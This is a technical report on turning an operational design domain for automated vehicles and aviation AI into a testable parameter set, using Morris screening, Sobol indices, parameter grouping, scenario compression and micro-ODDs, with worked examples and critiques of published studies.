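# Reducing an operational design domain to a testable set of parameters

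## Choosing the parameters and finding those that can be fixed

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated or AI-based system is designed to work safely. It usually starts as prose or a table of permitted conditions, such as motorways only, daylight, no heavy snow, and speeds up to a stated limit. To count the combinations it allows, engineers first have to turn the description into a list of parameters, each with a unit and a range or a set of categories. They divide each range into intervals, called bins, and treat each category as a bin of its own. One choice of bin for every parameter is a combination, and all the combinations together form a grid. Each added parameter multiplies the size of the grid, which soon becomes too large to test in full, so engineers ask which parameters they can hold at one value. Fixing a parameter with five bins divides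 the number of combinations by five, but it can also remove a dangerous condition from the tests without anyone noticing.

### From a written domain to a parameter list

A taxonomy supplies the first draft of the parameter list. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing the ODDs of automated vehicles, sorts conditions into scenery (fixed features such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (including weather and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) rewrites this taxonomy in a configuration language from Apple, and the result shows how many decisions a written domain leaves open. Lane width becomes a number between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, with 2.7 as the default. Direction of travel has two permitted values and no default, so the user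 of the template has to choose one. Defaults deserve some suspicion, because an engineer who leaves lane width unchanged has fixed it at 2.7 metres without deciding to.

A taxonomy describes the world in general, whereas hazard analysis starts from a harm, such as a collision, and identifies the conditions that could contribute to it. These tend to include conditions inside the machine as well as outside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives system health its own group of parameters, alongside environmental and operational ones. Its examples of system health parameters include failed sensors and damaged control surfaces.

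The component's own inputs change the list again. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) take each attribute of the whole system's domain and ask how the learned component perceives it. For a component that issues climb and descend advice, the difference in altitude between two aircraft replaces their absolute altitudes. Other attributes matter even though they are not explicit inputs. Weather, for example, affects the whole of a camera image. Sensor resolution, noise and mounting position belong on the list for the same reason. Subject-matter experts then review the list for correctness and completeness, ideally using the relevant standards and some independent datasets.

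The list needs all this effort because later steps cannot repair it. In the table format that Werner and colleagues take from ISO 34503, an unlisted attribute is assumed to have no effect on the system. They add that developers must validate this assumption, but the later steps give little help. Coverage is the share of listed combinations that have been tested, so if sun angle is not on the list, a test suite can reach 100% with every test run at the same sun angle. Sensitivity analysis ranks only the parameters that the analyst varies. A monitor in operation compares live conditions with the listed ranges, so it cannot check an unlisted condition.

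Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off function that engineers specify for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed at take-off, so if the engineers overlooked them when writing the requirement, valid data will look like outliers. The opposite error occurs with what they call novelty data, which lie inside the ODD on every listed parameter but would lie outside it if the description included one more. This error is harder to detect because checks against the listed ranges can't flag it.

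Werner and colleagues found parameters missing from an earlier ODD for aircraft collision avoidance, produced by the MLEAP research consortium. That ODD has six attributes, while theirs has 16 by their own count. The earlier list omits the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the training data unnoticed. It also omits turning ability, which can change the best advice to the pilot. Even a listed parameter may not be varied, though. Werner and colleagues include the pilot's reaction time but fix it at zero seconds, in line with previous research.

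If repeated runs of the same configuration give different results, that is a good reason to check the list for missing parameters. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, can vary in this way. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), it also leaves many internal variables unlogged by default, including how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in the scene. A condition that the simulator does not model at all causes no such variation, so engineers depend on hazard analysis, field data and experts to identify it.

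### Morris screening

After listing the parameters, the engineer identifies which ones can be fixed, either by holding them at one value or by treating their whole range as a single bin. Both approaches assume that the parameter does not affect the output enough to matter. Sensitivity analysis tests this assumption by varying the parameter, running the system, and measuring how much the output changes.

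How widely a parameter is varied matters a good deal. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) separates local analysis, which measures the slope of the output at one setting of the inputs, from global analysis, which uses the inputs' entire distributions. Measuring a slope takes only a few runs, but extending it to the whole range assumes that the system responds roughly linearly, which it does not do in most of the framework's hazard scenarios.

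The cheapest global method in common use is Morris screening. The manuals for two software packages, UQpy's *Morris Screening* and COMSOL's *Screening*, describe the same basic procedure for d parameters:

1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and divide each range into a small number of levels, which gives a grid.
2. Pick a grid point at random and run the system there.
3. Pick one parameter at random, move it by a step Δ, leave the others alone and run again. The change in output divided by Δ is that parameter's elementary effect.
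4. From the new point, move a different parameter, and carry on until each has moved once. This trajectory takes d + 1 runs and yields one elementary effect per parameter.
5. Repeat from r random starting points.

In symbols, the elementary effect of parameter k is

EEₖ = [Y(X₁, …, Xₖ + Δ, …, X_d) − Y(X₁, …, Xₖ, …, X_d)] / Δ

where Y is the output. The analyst then takes two numbers for each parameter, the mean size of its effects (ignoring sign) and their standard deviation. As the user guide Intelligent Scenario Modelling's *Morris* explains, the method can tell a negligible parameter from one with a linear, additive effect, and both from one whose effect is nonlinear or depends on other parameters. If four trajectories give effects of 3, 3, 3 and 3, the parameter adds a steady amount wherever the others stand. If they give 3, −3, 3 and −3, the plain average is zero and the parameter still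 matters a great deal; the large standard deviation gives it away.

The whole procedure costs r(d + 1) runs. Ten parameters and 20 trajectories need 220.

### Sobol indices

Morris screening gives a rough order. Sobol indices give shares. They start from the variance of the output when all parameters vary over their ranges, and ask how much of it belongs to each one. The first-order index of parameter i is

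Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To read it from the inside out: hold Xᵢ at some value, average the output over everything else, and see how much that average moves as Xᵢ changes. This is the share of variance that Xᵢ explains alone. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the parameters except Xᵢ. Here the analyst holds everything else still, lets only Xᵢ vary, and averages the variance that remains. Tᵢ therefore includes every interaction in which Xᵢ takes part, and the gap Tᵢ − Sᵢ measures how much of its influence depends on the company it keeps. For fixing, Tᵢ is the index that counts. When it is zero, changing Xᵢ makes no difference to this output anywhere, save on sets of conditions with zero probability.

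To estimate Tᵢ, the analyst draws two independent tables, A and B, each with N random settings. For each parameter i, the analyst then makes a hybrid table by copying A and replacing that parameter's column with the one from B. Each row of the hybrid differs from the matching row of A only in that parameter, and half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of Tᵢ. Running every row of A, B and the d hybrid tables takes N(d + 2) runs.

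Ten parameters at N = 1,000 therefore need 12,000 runs, compared with 220 for the Morris screen above. At five minutes a run, that is 1,000 hours of computing instead of about 18. Some models run fast enough that this doesn't matter. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), on radio links between vehicles and roadside units, sets N at 8,192 because its model is a closed formula. Driving simulators are much slower. CARLA tends to run slower than real time, and the longest run in the causal-inference study took over two hours to simulate a few minutes.

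The usual approach is therefore to find the influential parameters with the Morris method, then analyse them with a more computationally demanding one, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) also describes. Fitting a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, and analysing that instead also saves computation. But if the surrogate smooths over a small region of failures, the analysis will show that no parameter has any influence there. According to the same paper, Sobol indices require the output to be a single number and the parameters to be independent of one another. ODD parameters are often not independent, since rain, wet roads and poor visibility occur together.

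### A failure that first-order indices miss

Suppose a system fails exactly when parameter A lies in a certain 5% of its range and parameter B lies in a certain 10% of its range. Let both parameters vary independently and uniformly, and let Y be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the variance of Y is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975.

When A is in its bad 5%, Y averages 0.10 over all values of B; otherwise it averages 0. The variance of that average is 0.10² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.000475, which is 0.095 of the total variance, so the first-order index of A is 0.095. The same calculation for B gives 0.05² × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.000225, or an index of 0.045.

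For the total index of A, hold B still and let A vary. If B is in its bad 10%, the variance of Y is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475; otherwise it is zero. The average over B is 0.00475, so the total index is 0.955. For B the average is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0045 and the index is 0.905. (Total indices can add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts once for every parameter in it.)

| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
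|---|---|---|
| A | 0.095 | 0.955 |
| B | 0.045 | 0.905 |

An analyst who fixes every parameter with a first-order index below 0.10 would fix both A and B. Even if only B is fixed, at any value in the harmless 90% of its range, the failure cannot happen at any value of A, so every remaining test passes.

Total indices avoid this mistake, provided that the runs find the failure. A random sample of 200 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, which would leave no variance in the output to attribute to the parameters. A sample of 1,000 contains five failures on average, which is little data for estimating an index. Morris screening can do worse. A four-level grid has points only at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so if failures occur only when A is between 0.40 and 0.45, every elementary effect of both parameters is zero, however many trajectories the analyst runs. Small, sharp failure regions need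 a directed search, or an output that starts to change before the failure occurs.

### The Kempten lane-change study

*Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles* (Khatun, Litagin et al., 2023) used Sobol indices to carry out a reduction. It simulated one manoeuvre, in which an automated vehicle on a straight motorway in good weather moves from the right lane to the left while another vehicle approaches from behind in the left lane. The four parameters were the speeds of the two vehicles, the gap between them and the duration of the lane change. The output for the sensitivity analysis was time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles meet if neither changes course or speed.

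The team used two sets of inputs. One came from drone recordings of a German motorway and covered only three of the four parameters, because the recordings did not yield the lane-change duration. The other was sampled uniformly over the ranges of all four. With N at 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000, the formula above gives a total of 75,000 runs for the first set and 90,000 for the second. The team also compared four estimators, which are formulas for computing the indices from the same runs. Some estimates from the smaller samples made no sense, including a total index of −0.55 for a quantity that cannot be negative. The results for the uniform sample at N = 10,000, computed with the estimator the team preferred for large samples, are shown below beside the study's final ranges.

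| Parameter | First-order index | Total index | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of automated vehicle | 0.150 | 0.856 | 100–160 km/h | 100–160 km/h |
| Speed of vehicle behind | 0.102 | 0.826 | 120–160 km/h | 120–145 km/h |
| Gap | 0.037 | 0.0001 | 0–80 m | 64–80 m |
| Duration of lane change | 0.037 | 0.0001 | 1–3 s | 1–3 s |

The two speeds have modest first-order indices and very large total ones, as expected when the output depends on the difference between them. The speed of the vehicle behind ranks higher in the motorway recordings, while the speed of the automated vehicle ranks higher in the uniform sample. Using the recordings also creates a problem, because swapping columns between tables pairs the speed from one recorded manoeuvre with the gap from another, so some of the simulated traffic never occurred on that road.

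In the row for the gap, the total index is practically zero, yet the range shrinks more than any other, to a fifth of what it was. Khatun and colleagues computed the indices on time-to-collision and used them only to decide the order in which to vary the parameters, but they found the new ranges in a separate step, by checking whether the vehicles collided. If someone had used the indices to decide which parameters to fix, the gap would have been the obvious candidate, and the natural value to hold it at would have been its initial setting in the simulation, 65 metres. Every later test would then have run just inside the range the study calls safe, and none would have covered the 64 metres where collisions occur.

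There are also reasons to doubt the near-zero index itself. A first-order index cannot exceed the total index of the same parameter, so a first-order estimate of 0.037 and a total estimate of 0.0001 imply an estimation error of at least a few hundredths. And if time-to-collision were simply the gap divided by the closing speed, a gap drawn uniformly from 0 to 80 metres would have a total index of at least 0.25, whatever the speeds. The simulation may record time-to-collision at some later moment, which would change that calculation. But gap and duration are physically different quantities, and their practically identical indices are a good reason to inspect the recorded output before believing the ranking.

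The new ranges keep one eighth of the original volume. They describe where the lane change is safe, so they narrow the ODD itself. An engineer can leave the excluded gaps out of the tests only if the vehicle reliably avoids changing lanes at them. Khatun and colleagues leave verifying these limits to future work.

### The output decides the ranking

The gap in the Kempten study can occur elsewhere, because an index measures a parameter's influence on one chosen output, and choosing a different output can reverse the ranking. We can show this by adding a third parameter C, say traffic density, to the two-parameter failure example. C doesn't affect the failure but varies a penalty for slow driving uniformly between 0 and 1. Each run's score is that penalty, plus 1 if the run fails. C contributes 0.0833 to the variance of the score, and the failure contributes 0.005. C therefore gets a total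 index of 0.94, while A and B get about 0.05 each. When the output is failure alone, C gets exactly zero and A gets 0.955. An engineer who ranks parameters by average performance would keep C and be tempted to fix A and B, the two that cause the failure.

Whether a parameter can be fixed depends on which output is measured. In a study at the US standards institute NIST, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-based object detectors on stop signs, mostly in the CARLA simulator. They measured sensitivity by the detectors' average confidence and how far the detectors disagreed, which is simpler than a Sobol index. Poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, hurt detection most, and performance fell when signs were obstructed in bad weather. Road friction would seem a good candidate for fixing if confidence were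 the only output, since grip itself does not change the image. But Vassilev and colleagues also require confident detection before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance, which at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. Because the detectors do worse the farther away the sign is, friction should still be varied in the tests.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses the probability of injury as its output, which is closer still to what a safety engineer cares about. In its example, another vehicle partly blocks the lane ahead. The automated vehicle's speed dominates the risk, because higher speed goes with later detection and longer braking. Better control accuracy would hardly help. The paper sensibly recommends keeping cautious assumptions for parameters with little influence and spending the effort on refining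 the others. A parameter with little influence would therefore be fixed at an unfavourable value rather than a typical one, although the paper warns that cautious assumptions do not always produce cautious results.

Failure indicators, safety margins and averages each have a practical drawback. A failure indicator measures the right thing but is nearly always zero, so it needs many runs. A margin such as time-to-collision or distance to the nearest object changes on every run and can guide the analyst towards a failure that no run has yet produced. However, it helps only if it shrinks as failure approaches. An average over many runs almost inevitably hides rare events. A cautious rule is to compute total indices for both the margin and the failure indicator, and to fix a parameter only when its effect on both is negligible.

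De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, provide the most direct evidence on how much the choice of pass/fail criterion matters. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, they simulated scenarios from recorded German motorway traffic, first in full and then in simplified form with only a few parameters. They scored each simplification by whether it reproduced the same failures, using four driver models and three pass/fail criteria. In 3,620 simulations of another car cutting in, one driver model collided 349 times and let time-to-collision fall to one second or less 2,249 times. A second model collided 538 times but let time-to-collision fall that low in only 457 runs. Dropping the other car's sideways speed, so that it changed lanes instantly, made the simplified scenarios much worse at reproducing the failures in most cases. The first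 model's results under the two margin-based criteria were exceptions, and for those the parameter to keep was the other car's acceleration.

Reduction can still work. In *Feature Reduction for Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Lankhorst, de Gelder and colleagues (2026) compared ten reduction methods on three types of scenario, judging each by how well a classifier could still predict failures from the remaining features. Estimates of failure stayed reliable after a substantial cut and sometimes improved. Lankhorst's master's thesis on the same question, *Feature Reduction for Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), reports that a small fraction of the original features was enough. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) used sensitivity analysis to choose parameters for a motorway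 case, which made some of its search methods better at finding critical scenarios. All three studies evaluated the reduction by failures or critical situations, a connection that the Kempten indices lacked.

### From one version of the system to the next

Sensitivity indices apply only to the system for which they were computed. Retraining a neural network, replacing a camera or moving a braking threshold changes the relation between parameters and output, sometimes in a region where a parameter used to be harmless. The four driver models in the TNO study can be treated as four versions of a product. When the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the first model collides in 2,202 of 4,820 simulations, and another, which starts braking earlier, collides in six. In the scenario where a car cuts out of the lane, the simplification with constant speeds and an instant lane change missed so many failures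 of the two most cautious models that its score was almost zero. A better system may therefore need a more detailed parameter list than its predecessor, because its few remaining failures depend on details that matter only after the point where the old version would have failed.

The ranking of parameters can change with how the analysis is set up, even when the system stays the same. Hefele (2023), in *A Framework for Variance Based Sensitivity Analysis Applied to Stochastic Modelling*, computed Sobol indices for BMW's model of human drivers, which has more than 28 parameters. The indices depended heavily on the traffic scenario, the moment in the simulation at which she read the output, and how she defined the parameter.

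Sometimes a parameter ranking becomes obsolete because its results lead to a change in the system. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the finding that speed dominates the risk led to a new safety mechanism, which limits how much faster the vehicle may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Because this mechanism acts on speed, the top-ranked parameter, the old indices don't show which parameter ranks first once the mechanism is in place.

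A team that has fixed parameters therefore needs to repeat the screen when the system changes. A Morris screen takes only a few hundred runs, few enough to repeat for each release. Between releases, treating a weak parameter's whole range as one bin is safer than freezing it at one value. The collision-avoidance study later in this report uses a single bin for two of its variables. If each test draws a fresh value from that bin, a parameter that has become important has a chance of causing a visible failure, and the team can then look for the cause with refinement tests, which split the bin again.

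## Grouping related parameters

When several related parameters matter too much to hold constant, engineers can sometimes replace them with one. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make this the first step of the reduction method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, because grouping changes the set of parameters, and therefore the constraints and bins that later steps must define. For example, they combine precipitation type and intensity into a single precipitation condition. They warn that a group can mask distinctions that matter for safety. Their case study has only five variables and groups none of them, so it provides no evidence on how well grouping works.

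Grouping covers four rather different operations:

| Operation | Example | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Merging categories | Precipitation type and intensity become one precipitation level | Differences between conditions that share a level |
| Using a physical quantity | Two vehicle speeds become a closing speed | Effects that depend on the original speeds |
| Statistical compression | 53 numbers describing a braking manoeuvre become four | Brief or rare details, and the physical meaning of each parameter |
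| Splitting the system or the domain | Engineers test perception apart from braking, or one stretch of track at a time | Failures that arise between the parts |

### When a merge is safe

A merge is safe if all the original values in one group lead to the same safety outcome, whatever the other parameters are. Let x stand for the original values of the merged parameters, z for everything else in the ODD, g(x) for the group that contains x, and f(x, z) for the outcome, pass or fail. The condition is then:

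if g(x) = g(x′), then f(x, z) = f(x′, z) for every z.

This must hold for every z, so comparing two kinds of weather at one speed doesn't justify merging them. Both may be harmless at 50 km/h but differ at 100 km/h.

A weaker condition is sometimes enough. If the same value in the group is at least as dangerous as all the others at every z, a pass at that value covers the whole group. However, engineers can easily guess wrong about which value is worst, as the locomotive tests described below show.

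Similar names do not establish either condition. In both "heavy rain" and "heavy snow", "heavy" describes how much is falling, but a car's grip depends on what is lying on the road. Strong correlation doesn't establish them either, because it measures how often two parameter values occur together in the records, whereas a safe merge depends on what the system does under each. For example, if a team has 1,000 hours of driving records, there might be 880 hours with no rain and a dry road, 100 with rain and a wet road, 18 with a wet road but no rain, and two with rain falling on a road that is still dry. The correlation between rain and a wet road is then 0.90. If the team merges them into one "wet weather" parameter, its tests will probably all have rain falling. They will then miss a camera failure that occurs when a low sun reflects off a wet road after a shower, because that happens only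 in the 18 hours when the road is wet without rain.

### Precipitation as one parameter

Suppose an ODD lists four types of precipitation (rain, sleet, hail and snow) and five intensities (none, light, moderate, heavy and extreme). That makes 20 combinations. The four with intensity "none" all describe the same dry air, so merging them is safe. The engineer sorts the other 16 by visibility into five levels, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. With level 0 for dry air, 20 combinations become six levels. The assignments here are illustrative:

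| Type | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sleet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Snow | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the other parameters have 3,000 combinations between them, the total falls from 60,000 to 18,000, a cut of 70%.

Heavy rain and light snow are both in level 2, because a driver can see equally far in either, but they affect the road surface differently. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that friction between tyres and road limits how hard a vehicle can brake. On a level road the braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.5 on the rain-soaked road and 0.2 on the snowy one (round values for illustration), a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a one-second reaction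 time needs 61 metres to stop in the rain and 122 metres in the snow. If its sensors detect a stationary obstacle at 90 metres in both conditions, it stops in time in the rain but hits the obstacle in the snow.

The merge therefore fails the condition. A test suite that uses only heavy rain to represent level 2 would still count the level as covered, and every test could pass. Even "wet" doesn't specify a single friction value. The wet stopping distance in the NIST stop-sign study corresponds to a friction coefficient of about 0.25, half the value used here.

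Rain and snow that reduce visibility equally can also affect sensor returns differently. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Heavy rain tends to weaken the pulses that come back from an obstacle, whereas snowflakes can also reflect enough light to appear as points in empty air. A vehicle might therefore fail to detect an obstacle in rain and brake unnecessarily in snow.

Splitting the group by what the weather affects fixes this. One new parameter describes sensing and has five levels: clear, weak signal loss, strong signal loss, few false returns and many false returns. The other describes braking and has three: dry, wet and snow-covered. Heavy rain becomes strong signal loss on a wet road, and light snow becomes few false returns on a snow-covered one. The two parameters give 15 combinations instead of six, which brings the full grid to 45,000, a quarter fewer than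 the original 60,000. The grid can also include a wet road under a clear sky, which the original could not express. Hail still has to be classified, since a layer of hailstones is neither a wet road nor ordinary snow. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking any such group by sensitivity analysis or by temporarily splitting it again, which a later section covers.

### Replacing two speeds with a closing speed

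A physical quantity is a better basis for grouping than a name, because the engineer can work out what it leaves out. Consider a car that approaches a slower one from behind. If the car in front keeps its speed, the follower needs a gap of at least

Δv·ρ + Δv²/(2b)

where Δv is the closing speed, ρ the reaction time and b the follower's braking deceleration. The individual speeds do not appear, so replacing them with the closing speed loses nothing, provided that ρ and b do not depend on speed.

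If the car in front brakes hard, however, the individual speeds matter. Koopman and colleagues analyse the following-distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel and Mobileye used in their test fleet. Without the term for acceleration during the reaction time, and for a follower whose brakes are no better than the leader's, the rule requires a gap of

v_r·ρ + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

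where r marks the rear car and f the front one. Take a reaction time of one second, 6 m/s² of braking for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

| Rear speed | Front speed | Closing speed | Gap if front car keeps its speed | Gap if front car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 7.1 m | 27.5 m |
| 35 m/s | 30 m/s | 5 m/s | 7.1 m | 80.8 m |

The two rows have the same closing speed, yet one needs almost three times the gap of the other when the front car brakes. The gaps would still differ if the cars had equal brakes, because v_r² − v_f² is the closing speed multiplied by the sum of the two speeds. Adding the rear car's speed as a second parameter restores the missing information, but then the grouping no longer reduces the number of parameters.

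The altitude difference used in aircraft collision avoidance has a similar limit, because an aircraft close to the ground cannot safely follow advice to descend. The aircraft's own altitude therefore has to stay on the list of parameters, unless the ODD excludes flight near the ground.

Machine learning engineers combine inputs for a different reason, to make a model easier to train. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, gives the example of calculating speed from positions and times. EASA also expects developers to aim to remove multicollinearity, where some inputs can be calculated almost exactly from others. A model may well learn better without a redundant input, but the test list still needs the cases where the two inputs would not match, such as when a position sensor is faulty, because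 the calculated speed will then be wrong too.

### Compressing recorded scenarios

When no formula is available and a scenario takes dozens of numbers to describe, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) derives the new parameters from the data. The paper uses 63 hours of driving by 20 people, which included 1,150 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down and 289 of another vehicle cutting in. It describes each slowdown with 53 numbers: the leading vehicle's acceleration at 50 moments, its initial speed, the duration and the initial time gap. It describes each cut-in with 103: speed and sideways position at 50 moments, plus three other quantities.

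They compressed these lists with singular value decomposition, which works as follows:

1. Weight the numbers, so that acceleration does not count 50 times as much as duration just because it appears 50 times.
2. Subtract the average scenario from each recorded one.
3. Find the mixture of numbers along which the scenarios vary most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each mixture is a component.
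4. Keep the first d components and describe every scenario by its position on each.

An approximate scenario is then the average scenario plus a certain amount of each component. If σⱼ is the singular value of component j, which measures how much the scenarios vary along it, the first d components explain this share of the variance:

(σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / (sum of all σⱼ²)

Four components explained 90.4% of the variance for slowdowns, and three explained 84.5% for cut-ins. A 95% threshold would have required six and five, respectively. de Gelder and colleagues instead chose the number of components by generating new scenarios and measuring how closely they matched recorded ones that the method had not used, with a penalty for copying the training data. For slowdowns, four components scored 0.84 on this measure (lower is better), while four hand-picked parameters with an assumed smooth speed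 curve scored between 2.31 and 4.76. Compression can therefore give more realistic scenarios than a convenient formula. However, the study did not test a driving system in the compressed scenarios, so it does not show whether they would reveal the same failures.

There are reasons to doubt that they always would. The compressed versions of the five slowdowns that demanded the hardest braking kept the average deceleration, duration, initial speed and time gap, but smoothed out the acceleration. A short, sudden press of the brakes contributes little variance, so it may disappear even if it is what the system handles badly. The method also cannot fill gaps in its data. If the recordings contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, de Gelder and colleagues consider it unlikely that the method will generate any.

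The components also lack a simple physical meaning, which makes them awkward as axes of a test grid. For slowdowns, one unit of the second component shortens the scenario by 3.09 seconds and raises the leading vehicle's initial speed by 12.22 km/h. The average scenario lasts 4.73 seconds, so a grid point two units along this component, with the others at their averages, would describe a scenario that lasts −1.45 seconds. Two units is only about two standard deviations, so a grid over the components could easily include such impossible scenarios.

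ODD limits such as a maximum speed become conditions on several components at once. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (2021) describes how to generate scenarios from compressed data with one physical quantity, such as the time gap, fixed at a chosen value. This method makes the components easier to use, but the test team still has to report coverage in the ODD's units.

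### Looking for gaps in a principal component plot

Principal component analysis uses the same decomposition. In its concept paper, EASA suggests plotting the data on the first two or three components to look for missing cases. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly. An empty area may mean that the developers need to add examples there, and a dense cluster may also indicate an imbalance.

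An even plot can still conceal a gap. Suppose a test suite varies speed, fog density and how slippery the road is, and divides each into a low half and a high half. That gives eight combinations. The suite has 800 tests, spread evenly over only four of them:

| Speed | Fog | Slipperiness | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 200 |
| High | High | Low | 200 |
| High | Low | High | 200 |
| Low | High | High | 200 |

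The suite never combines high speed, dense fog and a slippery road. Yet every pair of these parameters appears in all four combinations, with 200 tests in each, and no two parameters are correlated. If speed and fog have a slightly larger spread than slipperiness after scaling, they are the first two principal components. The plot of these components then shows speed against fog and is evenly filled, even though half of the eight combinations of all three parameters are missing.

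Any two-dimensional plot shows points in the same place if they differ only in the directions it leaves out. The DS100 data science course notes *PCA II* warn that such a plot probably omits a lot of information unless the first two singular values are large and the rest relatively small. In the driving data of de Gelder and colleagues, the first two components explain only about 63% of the variance for each of the two scenario types.

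The plot can also give false alarms. A component usually mixes many parameters, and sums of many independent quantities tend to fall near the middle of their range, so a data set that fills its ODD evenly can look clustered. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, concludes that no single method or tool is enough to assess completeness (whether any required part of the ODD is missing from the data) and that the results need rigorous expert analysis. A principal component plot is an easy way to find some gaps, but a plot that shows none is weak evidence that none exist. Counting tests in each cell of the original grid, which EASA also suggests, would immediately find the four empty combinations in this example.

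### Testing functions separately

Engineers can divide the system so that each part depends on fewer parameters, instead of merging the parameters themselves. For example, the sun's position affects camera images but hardly affects how well the brakes work. *Functional Decomposition Approach* (Amersbach, 2020) develops this idea for automated driving. The method divides the driving function into independent layers with defined interfaces, sets pass criteria for each layer, assigns each parameter to the layers it influences and then generates tests for those layers.

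Suppose there are ten parameters with five bins each. Testing every combination on the complete system takes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, tests. If perception depends on seven of the parameters, and planning and braking together depend on seven, with four in common, testing the two parts separately takes 5⁷ + 5⁷ = 156,250 tests, fewer by a factor of 62.5. The saving shrinks quickly as the parts share more parameters, because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters in each part. If each part depends on nine parameters, the factor is only 2.5.

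The reduction in the number of tests also depends on how thorough they must be. If the team only needs to cover every pair of values, the complete system needs at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 combinations of values. Each part also needs at least 25, so splitting the system can double the number of tests, although tests of a single part may take fewer resources to run. Amersbach likewise found that the reduction depends strongly on the required coverage and on how finely the parameters are divided. The largest reduction was about a hundredfold. This figure doesn't account for faults that the separate tests would miss.

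Some faults appear only when the parts work together. Hard braking tips a car forward and changes the camera's view, so perception tests on a level vehicle omit the images the camera records during an emergency stop. A detector with flickering detections may pass its own tests, and a braking controller may pass with steady artificial detections, but together they could make the car brake, release and brake again. The interface criteria therefore have to cover delay and stability as well as detection distance, and the team still needs some tests of the complete system.

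### Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs

Engineers can divide the domain as well as the system. Koopman and colleagues proposed splitting the ODD into micro-ODDs, strictly bounded parts within which the vehicle can use limits that suit the local conditions. They did so because a single following distance that is safe in all conditions has to allow for an icy hill, which makes it needlessly long on flat, dry pavement. Kaakai and colleagues note that engineers can also link each part to its own validation tests.

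Dividing the domain reduces the number of tests only where a parameter drops out of at least one part. An ODD with four road types and 1,000 combinations of everything else has 4,000 combinations, whether the team tests the roads together or one at a time. But if pedestrian behaviour has five bins and the team assumes there are no pedestrians on motorways, the motorway part shrinks from 1,000 combinations to 200 and the total to 3,200. The tests then don't cover a driver who gets out of a broken-down car on a motorway.

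Schäfer and Cichon (2025) tried the approach on a small scale in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*. They tested KaITrain, an open-source system for driving trains on sight, in a simulation of the Munich North shunting yard. The test covered one manoeuvre, from a dead-end track into an arrival track, in sunny weather around midday. They divided the route into four micro-ODDs, starting a new one wherever the track layout changed. The obstacles were plain cubes with edges from 0.5 to 3 metres in half-metre steps, plus a case with no cube. Eight scenario variations, each run with all seven obstacle cases, made 56 test runs.

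On the sections with switches, the locomotive stopped correctly for cubes smaller than 2 metres on its own track. Larger cubes, including a 3-metre one roughly the size of a freight wagon, caused failures because the software's default settings did not group their lidar points into objects properly. A team that tested only the smallest cube, assuming it was the worst case, would have missed these failures.

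The cubes also merge categories, since they stand for people, animals and objects. Schäfer and Cichon justify this by noting that the detector checks whether anything is in the way without classifying it. That makes an obstacle's type irrelevant, but not necessarily its shape or surface. The detector discards clusters with too few lidar points, so it could miss a thin or dark object where it would detect a cube of the same height, and tests that use only cubes can't rule this out.

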